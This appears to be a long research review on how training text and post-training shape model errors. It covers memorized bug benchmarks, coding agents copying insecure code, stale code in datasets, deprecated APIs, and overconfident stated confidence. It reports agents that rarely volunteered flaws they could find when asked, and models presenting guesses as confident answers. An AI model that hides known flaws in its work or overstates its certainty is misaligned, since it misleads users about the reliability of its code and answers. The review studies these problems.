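GPT-4o made far fewer exact copies on the newer code, which suggests that it had memorized much of Defects4J. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) found 80% of the Defects4J projects in the Stack, a dataset used to train code models. CodeGen, an older model, predicted the next five tokens of the corrected Defects4J files exactly 82% of the time, 34 percentage points more often than for new code. Llama 3.1 showed much less evidence of memorization.

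The balance between buggy and correct completions hardly changed on the newer code, so memorization probably doesn't explain the balance. The scoring may partly explain it. The bug and the fix are usually so alike that a line resembling one also resembles the other, and a model that couldn't tell them apart would end up with about half of each. Nobody ran the completed code to test it. Choosing the most typical of several completions didn't help much, since about half of the chosen completions that resembled the bug or the fix were still buggy.

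The code before a bug can make both programmers and models more likely to write it. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a programmer setting up the second of two objects, `p1` and `p2`, wrote `p1` where `p2` belonged, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. Every bug in these collections is a line that a programmer wrote with the same preceding code in view, and it got past whatever checks the project had. The information needed for the fix may be in another file that the model never received. Because the collections contain only places where a programmer made a mistake, they are also poor evidence of how often models write bugs in ordinary code. GPT-4 completed 29.85% of ordinary lines exactly as the programmer had, but matched the fix for only 12.27% of the bug-prone ones.

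### Changing only the surrounding code

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, directly tested how surrounding code influences coding agents, which are models that can read files, edit them and run programs. They removed code from real C and C++ projects at a place where a known security flaw had occurred, and asked agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions. In one, similar code elsewhere in the project contained the proper safety check, and in the other it didn't. The researchers then ran the agents' code on an input known to trigger the flaw.

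All five agents wrote much less secure code when the similar code was insecure. On average, the share of working solutions without the flaw was 35.4 percentage points lower. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in the second half of 2026, so the weakness is not limited to older models.

The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application next to finished ones that they didn't need to read. Compared with having no neighbors, insecure neighbors lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points, and secure neighbors raised it by 4.4. Neighbors whose flaws couldn't occur in the new program made little consistent difference. The agents therefore seem to copy particular patterns. If they had inferred from a few flaws that the project's authors were careless and written carelessly throughout, as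 the persona hypothesis might suggest, the unrelated flaws should have mattered too.

Telling the agents to be careful with existing code reduced the influence of insecure examples in the C and C++ projects but didn't remove it. In the web applications, the same warning also reduced the benefit of secure examples, compared with telling agents to follow the existing style.

The agents in these experiments read the existing code in the files they were given, so the results don't measure what the agents learned in training. But insecure code from either source can end up in the other. If a developer accepts the insecure code, it becomes an example for the next agent, and if the project is public, it may enter a later model's training data.

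### Stale copies in the training data

Many bugs stay in training data after somebody has fixed them. When a programmer copies a file into another project, a later fix to the original doesn't reach the copy. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked for outdated copies by matching the Stack v2 against an archive of the change history of nearly all public projects. Of about 583 million files, 17.30% had a newer version somewhere, and 17.31% of those had a newer version that fixed a bug. That is about 3% of the collection, or some 17 million files.

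The researchers identified fixes by searching programmers' notes for words such as "fix", "bug" and "error". When they checked 20 of these changes by hand, three weren't clearly bug fixes. The search also misses fixes programmers described in other words and bugs nobody has noticed.

The smallest, most heavily filtered version of the Stack v2 has a smaller share of stale files, but the same calculation still gives about 1.5%. It includes 19,944 files with a known security flaw that a newer version of the file fixes, covering 6,947 publicly listed vulnerabilities. Removing near-duplicates doesn't solve this, because the copy that remains may be the one with the flaw. The updates were old enough to include, since half of them dated from June 2020 or earlier and the dataset came out in 2024.

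Jahanshahi and Mockus didn't test whether training on these files makes models write worse code, but the four exposure groups give some indirect evidence that it does. Adding the corrected file without removing the old one might not help much, since StarCoder2-7B wrote the bug about as often after training on both versions as after training on the buggy one alone.

### Outdated interfaces

Code can also go out of date without containing a bug. Developers of a programming library sometimes deprecate a command, which means it still works for now but programmers should switch to a replacement. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites earlier research in which programmers eventually replaced only 22% of deprecated uses. The old command therefore stays common in public code, and a model that matches the frequencies in that code will keep suggesting it. In another study the paper cites,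 37.4% of the commands GPT-3.5 suggested were deprecated.

More recent results suggest that the problem persists, at least in some models. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) used tasks that a model could solve with either a current or a deprecated command, and scored the answers twice. When moving existing code to another version of a library, the best of its customized models solved 80.49% of tasks if deprecated commands counted as correct and 50.00% if they didn't, so nearly four in ten of its working solutions used a deprecated command. When the model wrote new code, the gap was only 4.88 points, though it also solved far fewer tasks. Surrounding code may also explain this difference, since code that needs moving is likely to contain the deprecated command.

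Developers can try to correct a model's use of deprecated commands with further training. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a method that makes deprecated commands less likely and their replacements more likely, and reports that it worked without harming the models' general coding ability. But libraries keep changing, so developers would have to repeat the training regularly.

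### Whether models warn about insecure code

A model that repeats or builds on insecure code could still warn the user about it. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, gave 300 Stack Overflow questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The questions contained insecure code but didn't ask about security. Stack Overflow users had pointed out the problem in an answer or comment for half of them. Nobody had for the other half, and the researchers rewrote the code in those questions, for example by renaming variables, to make the models less likely to recognize it.

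| Model | Warned, site users had flagged the flaw | Warned, nobody had and code rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3 | 28% | 12.6% |
| Claude 3 | 22% | 12% |

In one question, a programmer asked why extra characters appeared at the end of web addresses. The programmer's code also turned off certificate checks, a weakness common in Stack Overflow answers about encrypted connections. All three models fixed the address problem, but none mentioned the disabled checks.

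The higher rates for flagged questions may mean the models learned from the users' warnings. But people probably notice obvious flaws more often than subtle ones, and models might also detect them more often. The rewriting could also have made the flaws harder to spot, so the gap doesn't reliably measure what the models memorized.

These models are old, but newer agents rarely volunteer warnings about their own code either, though they can often find the flaws when asked. Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether the insecure code they had just written contained any bugs, and the agents identified the specific flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. In the messages handing over their work, Claude Opus 5.5 had raised the problem 11.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5 5.9%, and the other three agents never. When asked to explain their choices, the agents usually answered that they had followed similar code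 elsewhere in the project.

### Training with automatic tests

Developers now train models on programming tasks that a computer can grade by running the code. This training rewards solutions that pass the tests, even if they were rare in the pretraining text, so it should reduce inherited bugs that make a test fail. It doesn't discourage flaws that the tests don't check for. For example, a program that unpacks archives can handle every normal archive correctly and still let a malicious one write files outside the destination folder.

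Current coding agents pass functional tests much more often than security tests. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, with instructions that described what the program should do but never mentioned security. The agents' code passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that also passed the security tests on only 25.1%. The researchers favored difficult cases, so these rates don't apply to everyday programming.

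We would expect this if training with automatic tests had made models less likely to inherit bugs that break a program but had done much less about hidden security flaws. It isn't proof, because the security tests may be harder to pass, and the flaws may come from the task or the surrounding code instead of the training text. A direct test would compare the same model before and after such training, on bugs known to be in its pretraining data. Developers can also include attacks in the training tests, which would reward a model for avoiding a flaw even when most of the code it learned from contains it.

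## Where a model's confident wording comes from

A model that has learned an error can state it flatly, hedge it or give a numerical confidence in it. The wording might come from the same pages as the error. If most pages about knuckle cracking say flatly that it causes arthritis, a model could learn the claim and the flat tone together. Or it might learn how sure to sound separately, from general writing habits and from post-training, and use much the same tone for whatever it answers. A reader could then infer little from confident wording about the evidence behind an answer.

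### Certainty in questions, doubt in answers

People who sound sure on the web are often the ones who don't know the answer. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) counted epistemic markers in the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text. Stack Exchange is the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow.

| Phrases | Uses per million words of questions | Uses per million words of answers |
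|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

After adjusting for the amount of text in each, 73% of the phrases expressing certainty were in questions and 66% of those expressing doubt were in answers. The researchers read a sample of posts to find out why. In questions, people often wrote "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", or to rule out something they had already checked. In answers, "I think" was often a polite way to give instructions, as in "I think you meant to write...".

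Hedged text can be more informative than confident text. Someone who writes "I think this should work" is usually offering a solution, while someone who writes "I'm sure" is often stuck. A model that predicts such pages well would learn to expect useful content after a hedge.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how markers in a prompt affect a model's accuracy by adding 50 of them to trivia questions. A prompt might read "What is the capital of France? I think it's". On questions about capitals, GPT-3 was right 14% of the time after "We realize it's" and every time after many other phrases. On general trivia, it was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Across four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 47% after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty. GPT-4 was also more accurate after expressions of doubt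 on general trivia, but only by about three points.

Percentages in the prompt had a similar effect. Accuracy usually peaked when the prompt expressed 70% to 90% certainty, and fell at 100%. The researchers read 100 uses of "100%" in the Pile and found that 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

The corpus could plausibly explain these results, but the team didn't test this by training a model on altered text. Much of the difference came from verbs such as "realize", which presuppose that the answer is already known and are an odd way to begin an answer. On general trivia, a prompt with no marker scored 63%, better than either of the two phrases above. The experiment also tested only markers that a person put in the prompt, and how a model responds to those could differ from how it chooses its own.

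### Hedging by convention

Models without post-training show what tone a model learns from text prediction alone. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century. In its training texts, an official often begins a detailed answer with the formula "this foolish minister does not know". The model used such expressions in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions but only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones, whereas a reader would want them more often on unfamiliar questions.

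The model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. The model therefore had some information that could have supported a hedge, though an improbable prompt isn't quite the same as an uncertain answer.

Chen and colleagues then tested seven existing models that had no post-training either. Four English GPT-2 models hedged in 2.7% to 5.7% of their answers. Three Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia and other web text, hedged in at most 0.7%. None of the seven hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. Given the words "The population of Mars is approximately", the largest GPT-2 model continued with "6.6 billion people".

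The paper's results fit the idea that models learn hedges as part of a genre. Encyclopedia articles rarely hedge, so a wrong date in Wikipedia has the same flat tone as the correct dates around it. But the paper's conclusion that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model hedges is too strong, because the corpora also differ in language, size and subject, and the Japanese test had only five questions of each kind. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions in Classical Chinese comes from seven saved copies of a single training run, so it could be partly chance.

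Post-trained assistants use more markers, but, as Liu and Cohan found, what a marker indicates varies between sets of questions. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured how often seven models were right when they used a particular phrase, such as "fairly certain". When the researchers used these accuracies to predict accuracy on new questions from the same set, the average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points. When they predicted accuracy on a different set, it rose to 17.7 points. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

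How often answers with a given confidence phrase were right depended mostly on the model's overall accuracy on the question set. A model that used "fairly certain" regardless of difficulty would produce this pattern, because it would be mostly right on easy questions and often wrong on hard ones. More accurate models were more consistent, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better than those tested, the best of which was GPT-4o.

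### Tracing a stated confidence to training text

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) developed TracVC, a method for finding out which kind of training text shapes a model's stated confidence. They applied it mainly to OLMo models, whose training text is public, using 4,817 questions from five collections.

The model answers a question. A second prompt then asks for the probability that the answer is correct, and the model gives a number between 0 and 1. A search engine finds the ten training texts whose distinctive words overlap most with the question and answer, and the ten that overlap most with the second prompt and the number. For a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, the first group might contain pages about the prison. The second group contains texts that use words such as "confidence", whatever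 their subject.

The next step estimates how much each text influenced the model. For any text, the training algorithm can compute a gradient, which describes how small changes in the model's numbers would change its loss on that text. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one should also make the other more likely. For each retrieved text $d$, TracVC computes

$$\psi(d) = \frac{\nabla \ell(d) \cdot \nabla \ell(q,a,p,c)}{\lVert\nabla \ell(d)\rVert \, \lVert\nabla \ell(q,a,p,c)\rVert}$$

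where $\ell$ is the loss. The score is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. To save computation, the researchers use only the gradient for the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model.

Finally, TracVC compares the score of every content text with that of every confidence text, which makes 100 pairs per question. The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of pairs in which the content text scores higher divided by the number in which the confidence text does. A ratio above 1 suggests that texts about the subject of the question have more influence, while a ratio below 1 suggests that texts about expressing confidence do, even if they have nothing to do with the question.

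| Model | Pretraining texts | Post-training texts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

Leaving ties aside, a ratio of 0.78 means content texts won 44% of the comparisons, and 1.42 means they won 59%. The two OLMo2 models therefore differ less than they may appear to from the ratios, and both kinds of text seem to matter in each. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but one 13-billion-parameter model and two smaller ones are too few to show an effect of size.

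The ratio also may not measure influence on the stated confidence at all. When the researchers left the number $c$ out of the calculation, the ratio hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as evidence that the method is robust. But the second gradient covers the question, the answer and the request as well as the number, so the score may mostly reflect how similar a training text is to the whole exchange. If so, the ratio would be about the same whether the model had given 0.2 or 0.95.

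The result also depends on the choice of statistic. For OLMo2-13B, content texts won fewer of the comparisons but had higher influence scores on average. Twenty texts are also a tiny sample of the training data, and the search, like OLMoTrace, misses paraphrases. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that one text can belong to both groups, and that such influence estimates sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining the model without a text. TracVC is best read as a first attempt at the question, with weak evidence that generic talk about confidence plays a part.

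### What raters reward

Post-training can change a model's tone directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains to get high scores from it. If the raters dislike hedging, the reward model can learn to score hedged answers lower, and the language model can then learn to hedge less.

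In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of confident wording at each stage of training. Among GPT-3 and Llama 2 models, the versions with only pretraining used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and the versions with RLHF did the opposite. A GPT-3 version trained on example answers but without RLHF still favored doubt, which suggests that RLHF changed the balance.

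The team then gave an open reward model short answers about capital cities. Plain answers, with no marker of certainty or doubt, scored 4.03 on average, answers with a marker of certainty 0.82, and answers with a marker of doubt −1.86. The reward model therefore favored plain answers over emphatic ones, and readers in the same study trusted the two about equally.

The raters' choices showed a weaker version of the same preference. In the human comparisons used to train that reward model, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, so the raters had a mild bias against doubt. They did not favor added certainty, since expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The bias against doubt might partly reflect quality, because people tend to hedge when their answer is weak, and a rater could reject such an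 answer for its content.

Later research also links post-training to overconfidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues in which RLHF further inflated stated confidence. Post-training can also make the probabilities a model assigns to its answers less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning.

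### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues also describe a pressure toward confident answers that comes from how tests are scored, not from people's taste in wording. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where $p$ is 1/365.

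Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-three chance of guessing each of the other 30. The first responds "I don't know" to those 30 and scores 70. The second always guesses and scores 80 on average, with 20 wrong answers. A developer who picks the higher-scoring model will keep the one that presents guesses as answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a decent answer with invented details.

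They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table gives this score for several probabilities. "I don't know" still earns zero, so a model should answer only where the number is positive.

| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | Penalty 3 ($t$ = 0.75) | Penalty 9 ($t$ = 0.9) |
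|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for $t$ = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the model that admits ignorance still scores 70 in the example above, and the one that guesses drops to 60.

Some school exams have used such penalties, and the calculation is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much of a finished model's behavior the calculation explains, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train two models under different grading rules and compare them. Their proof is also about whether to answer or abstain. A model that wrote "I'm only 30% sure, but I think it's March 7" could get full marks from a grader that checks only the date, so right-or-wrong grading more clearly rewards guessing than sounding certain.

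A penalty for wrong answers would also do little about misconceptions a model has already absorbed. Suppose it gives the wrong answer "arthritis" a probability of 70% because 70% of pages give that answer. At a threshold of 0.5, the model's expected score for answering, based on its own probabilities, is 0.4 points, so it answers and loses a point. Training on many such questions could teach it to lower its confidence in popular myths, but only where the answer key is correct.

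### Components that raise stated confidence

Zhao and colleagues looked for the source of inflated confidence inside two post-trained models with 3 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. To measure how strongly a model leaned toward high ratings, the researchers took the average raw score it gave to ratings from 70 to 99 and subtracted the average for ratings from 0 to 30.

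They focused on wrong answers that the model had rated highly. They made a second version of each conversation, changing only the wrong answer to the correct one. They then selected the cases in which this change made the model much less confident and estimated which connections inside the model accounted for the drop.

A small part of each network accounted for most of the effect. Removing 3,000 of the Qwen model's roughly 528,000 connections reduced its leaning towards high ratings by 75% to 79%. In the Llama model, the drop was about 74%. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across three sets of questions.

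The researchers then adjusted the ten highest-ranked components while the model was rating its answers. They subtracted half the average difference between the activations for the confident wrong answers and the substituted correct ones. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.063 for Llama. The improvement was smaller on MMLU, where the error fell at best by about a third for Qwen and 57% for Llama. Stronger adjustments eventually made calibration worse again.

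A cruder method, which replaced the components' activations with a fixed average, reduced Llama's calibration error on PopQA even further, to 0.018. But it gave a worse Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, at 0.161 against 0.146 for the gentler adjustment. Since the model's confidence matched its accuracy better on average, the worse Brier score means that its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The model may have come closer to giving every answer the same low rating.

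These results favor the view that models learn tone separately from facts. The same components were behind stated confidence across subjects, and in control tests with substituted answers they responded to the chosen answer largely regardless of whether it was correct. If stated confidence came from what a model had learned about each fact, these components should have varied with the subject and responded to correctness. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the components produce a high rating by default. The experiment doesn't show how they came to do this, because both models had already been through post-training. Comparing copies saved before and after each training stage would help, and the researchers name this as a next step.

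### Changing only the tone

Developers can train a model to change its wording while trying to keep the content of its answers the same. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples several answers to each question and estimates confidence from how often they contradict each other. It then adds a hedge that matches this confidence to the original answer and trains the model on the result. The hedge doesn't change the answer's content, so the training should mainly affect how the model expresses doubt.

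That method shows how to teach tone separately, but not whether a model also learns tone from the pages where it learned a fact. None of the experiments above tests this directly, because none varies only how confidently the training text states its claims. The Classical Chinese, English and Japanese corpora differ in too many other ways, and TracVC examines models after training.

A technique from research on readers' trust could supply the missing control. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) produced hedged, neutral and confident versions of the same explanation by swapping words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely", whether or not the explanation contained an error. Researchers could do the same to training passages about invented facts, hedging a random half of the facts and stating the rest flatly. Because hedged sentences may be harder to learn, they would compare the model's stated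 confidence between facts whose answers it gives similar probabilities. The model should state less confidence in the hedged facts if it learns tone along with each fact, and about the same confidence in both halves if it learns tone as a general habit.

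## How confident models are when they are wrong

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, researchers can compare that number directly with how often the model is right, which is harder to do with confident wording. They can also ask people the same questions to see whether the model is only as overconfident as the people whose text it learned from.

### People and models on the same questions

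Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, put 2,000 yes-or-no questions to five models and to people recruited online. A program wrote the questions by combining facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, so the models were unlikely to have seen the questions in training. A question might ask whether the novelist Haruki Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. The payment scheme rewarded people for reporting their true confidence.

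| Who answered | Right | Stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |
| OpenAI o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 |

These averages mix right and wrong answers, but they set a minimum for the average confidence of the wrong ones. Even if GPT-4o had stated 100% confidence for every right answer, its wrong answers would need to average $(0.94 - 0.68)/0.32$, or about 81%, to produce an overall figure of 94%.

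People's and models' confidence ratings differed mainly below 100%. When people were 100% sure, they were right 81% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 at full confidence. But people rated more than a third of their answers at around 50%, and were right on 54% of those. GPT-4o rarely gave ratings that low, and its accuracy fell by about 25 points for every 10-point drop in confidence, so its answers rated at 90% were right only slightly more than half the time.

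The researchers left out 43 of 588 participants, who had often stated less than 50% confidence. On a yes-or-no question, someone with less than 50% confidence in one answer should choose the other. Including these participants would lower people's average confidence by only one or two percentage points.

In a second experiment, people answered first and could then revise. Seeing a model's answer and its stated confidence raised their accuracy by about 7 points but also raised their overconfidence by 7.6 points, to nearly three times the original level.

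### Hard questions and easy ones

People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence of Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o with human results that the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy published in 2008. The original questions weren't available, so the team tested the models on science questions at high-school, college and expert level. Because the questions differed, only the patterns of confidence can be compared with the human results, not the exact levels.

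The models also showed the effect, and their confidence varied even less with difficulty than people's did. GPT-4o got 94.8% of high-school biology questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.9 points. On expert chemistry, it got 35.0% right, with an ECE of 48.5 points. Asking GPT-4o how many of ten questions it could answer, without having it answer them, reduced its ECE on expert chemistry to 16.1 points. On easy tests, the same method could make calibration worse. It raised Llama's ECE on college biology from 1.4 to 17.1 points.

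Michael and colleagues tested eleven models: GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, two Llama 3.1 models, and Claude Haiku 3, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Across all the question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, but mostly underconfident on easy science trivia and reading comprehension.

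To vary difficulty without changing the subject, researchers told models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age at which the person would die and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. For the 20-year range, models stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. For the 1-year range, they stated 34.2%, and the true figure was 9.6%. Stated confidence fell by only 46 percentage points between the two ranges, while the true probability fell by 82.

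Any confidence estimate, human or machine, will produce this effect if it varies too little with difficulty. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 on the lifespan task, compared with 0.150 for the other models.

### Figures for newer models

Results for models from 2026 vary widely. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored 15 models by the Brier score, a squared error, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best, at 0.103, and Opus was underconfident on all four types of question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for random guesses always stated with 25%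 confidence.

One volunteer with internet access and a minute per question got a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models, despite getting fewer answers right. Someone who is right with frequency $p$ and always states $p$ as their confidence gets a score of $p(1-p)$. That is 0.208 for the volunteer, who was right 70.5% of the time, and 0.143 for Gemini, which was right 82.7% of the time. The volunteer's judgment about individual questions therefore halved the score, while Gemini's cut it by 28%, though one person is a very small sample.

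In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions as agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98, but only about 82% of them were right (43 of 241 were wrong). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the audit's "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in its "buried" condition.

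Models can also misjudge what they will be able to do. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that proved suitable, its average forecast was 61.7%, and it settled 9, or 10.3%. Some overestimation is likely when the model chooses the problems, because it is more likely to pick a problem if it overrates its chance of settling it. The forecasts still helped rank the problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

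OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, so these figures may not apply to its best current models. But the model tested was still overconfident, even though it could settle open problems in mathematics.

### Popular wrong answers

A model's training text helps to explain which wrong answers it gives. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters on questions about film directors, song performers and basketball players' birthplaces. They measured how well known each answer was by counting its linked Wikipedia pages in different languages. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the subject of the question.

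About 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, depending on the topic, were better known than the right answer. Between 20% and 40% appeared more often than the right answer alongside the subject of the question. When asked who directed a film, a model might wrongly name a more famous director or the film's producer.

The evidence that the model prefers famous names is strong only for basketball, where the median wrong city had 186 linked pages, the median right city had 75, and the model repeatedly gave the same few cities. For films, the median was lower for wrong answers (5 linked pages) than for right ones (21). A rate near 40% is also not by itself evidence of a preference, because the wrong name would be better known than the right one about half the time by chance.

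Popularity also correlated with confidence, measured by answer probability. Among wrong answers about films and songs, those that appeared in more articles with the subject tended to get higher probabilities, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.66. The correlation was no weaker in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones. For basketball there was almost no correlation, perhaps because few articles mention both a given player and a given city.

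Wrong answers still appeared with the subject in far fewer articles than right answers did, so a rare pairing suggests that the answer is wrong. Ni and colleagues used this to correct the models' confidence. They trained a small neural network on half of the questions to predict whether an answer was right from the answer probability and the popularity counts. On the other half, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

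Most of that improvement doesn't depend on popularity. A standard method that only rescales the answer probabilities lowered confidence in wrong answers to 0.305 and ECE to 0.038. The same neural network without the popularity counts reached an ECE of 0.052. Popularity mainly helped separate right answers from wrong ones. With the count of shared articles, a random right answer outranked a random wrong one 87.7% of the time, up from 84.0%.

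The starting figure of 0.765 probably also exaggerates the problem, because it averages the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If a model gives a director's first name a probability of 0.3 and then the surname 0.99, the average is 0.645, although the model would produce the full name only about 30% of the time.

The study is correlational, and Wikipedia counts only approximate what the models read. Even so, it suggests one way that accurate human text can mislead a model. An article that correctly names a film's producer also strengthens the association between the producer and the film.

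### Telling a misconception from ignorance

A model can give a confident wrong answer because it holds a misconception or because it lacks knowledge, and asking it about alternative answers can help show which. A model with a misconception should accept one answer and reject the others, while a model that knows nothing about the subject may accept whatever answer the question suggests. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, tested this by having a model produce several rival answers, called distractors, and rate each one in a separate conversation.

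Only one of the rival answers can be right, so the confidences should add up to no more than 1. If they add up to more, the method divides the confidence in the original answer, $c(a_0)$, by the total:

$$c_{norm}(a_0) = \frac{c(a_0)}{\max\left(1, \sum_i c(a_i)\right)}$$

The sum includes the model's confidence in the original answer. A separate model reduces the weight of distractors that repeat each other or don't contradict the original answer. If a model gives each of four birth years a confidence of 0.6, the total is 2.4 and the corrected confidence for each is 0.6 / 2.4, or 0.25. But if it gives the misconception "arthritis" 0.9 and "nothing" 0.1, the total is 1 and the confidence in the misconception stays at 0.9.

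If misconceptions caused most wrong answers, the confidence totals should be similar for right and wrong answers. With Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, both the mean and median totals were higher for wrong answers, as expected if the model didn't know the answers. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. In one case, the researchers asked it how many years a certain scholar had been Mufti of Tunisia. GPT-4.1 answered two with 100% confidence, though the correct answer is three. It then gave either 80% or 100% confidence to every other number from one to ten.

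These results suggest that ignorance is the more common cause on such questions, but they don't rule out misconceptions. The averages could include a minority of wrong answers with totals near 1, and some wrong answers had totals near 0, which is appropriate doubt. We would also expect ignorance to be the main cause of errors on quizzes about obscure facts. Running the test on common myths would tell us more about inherited errors.

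The correction works well when a model is wrong because it doesn't know the answer. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, dividing by the total reduced expected calibration error from 0.547 to 0.164. Averaging the result with a measure of agreement among repeated answers reduced the error further, to 0.089.

### What agreement among samples can reveal

Agreement among repeated answers is a popular measure of confidence because it needs no access to a model's internals. If a model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, two samples agree with probability

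$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

If a model guesses a birthday at random, the chance that two of its answers agree is 1/365, so a few samples are enough to show that the model is guessing. If it gives the wrong answer "arthritis" 90% of the time and the right answer "nothing" 10% of the time, the chance is 0.82, and it would still be 0.82 if the percentages were reversed. Agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, so it can't be used to tell a firmly learned myth from a firmly learned fact.

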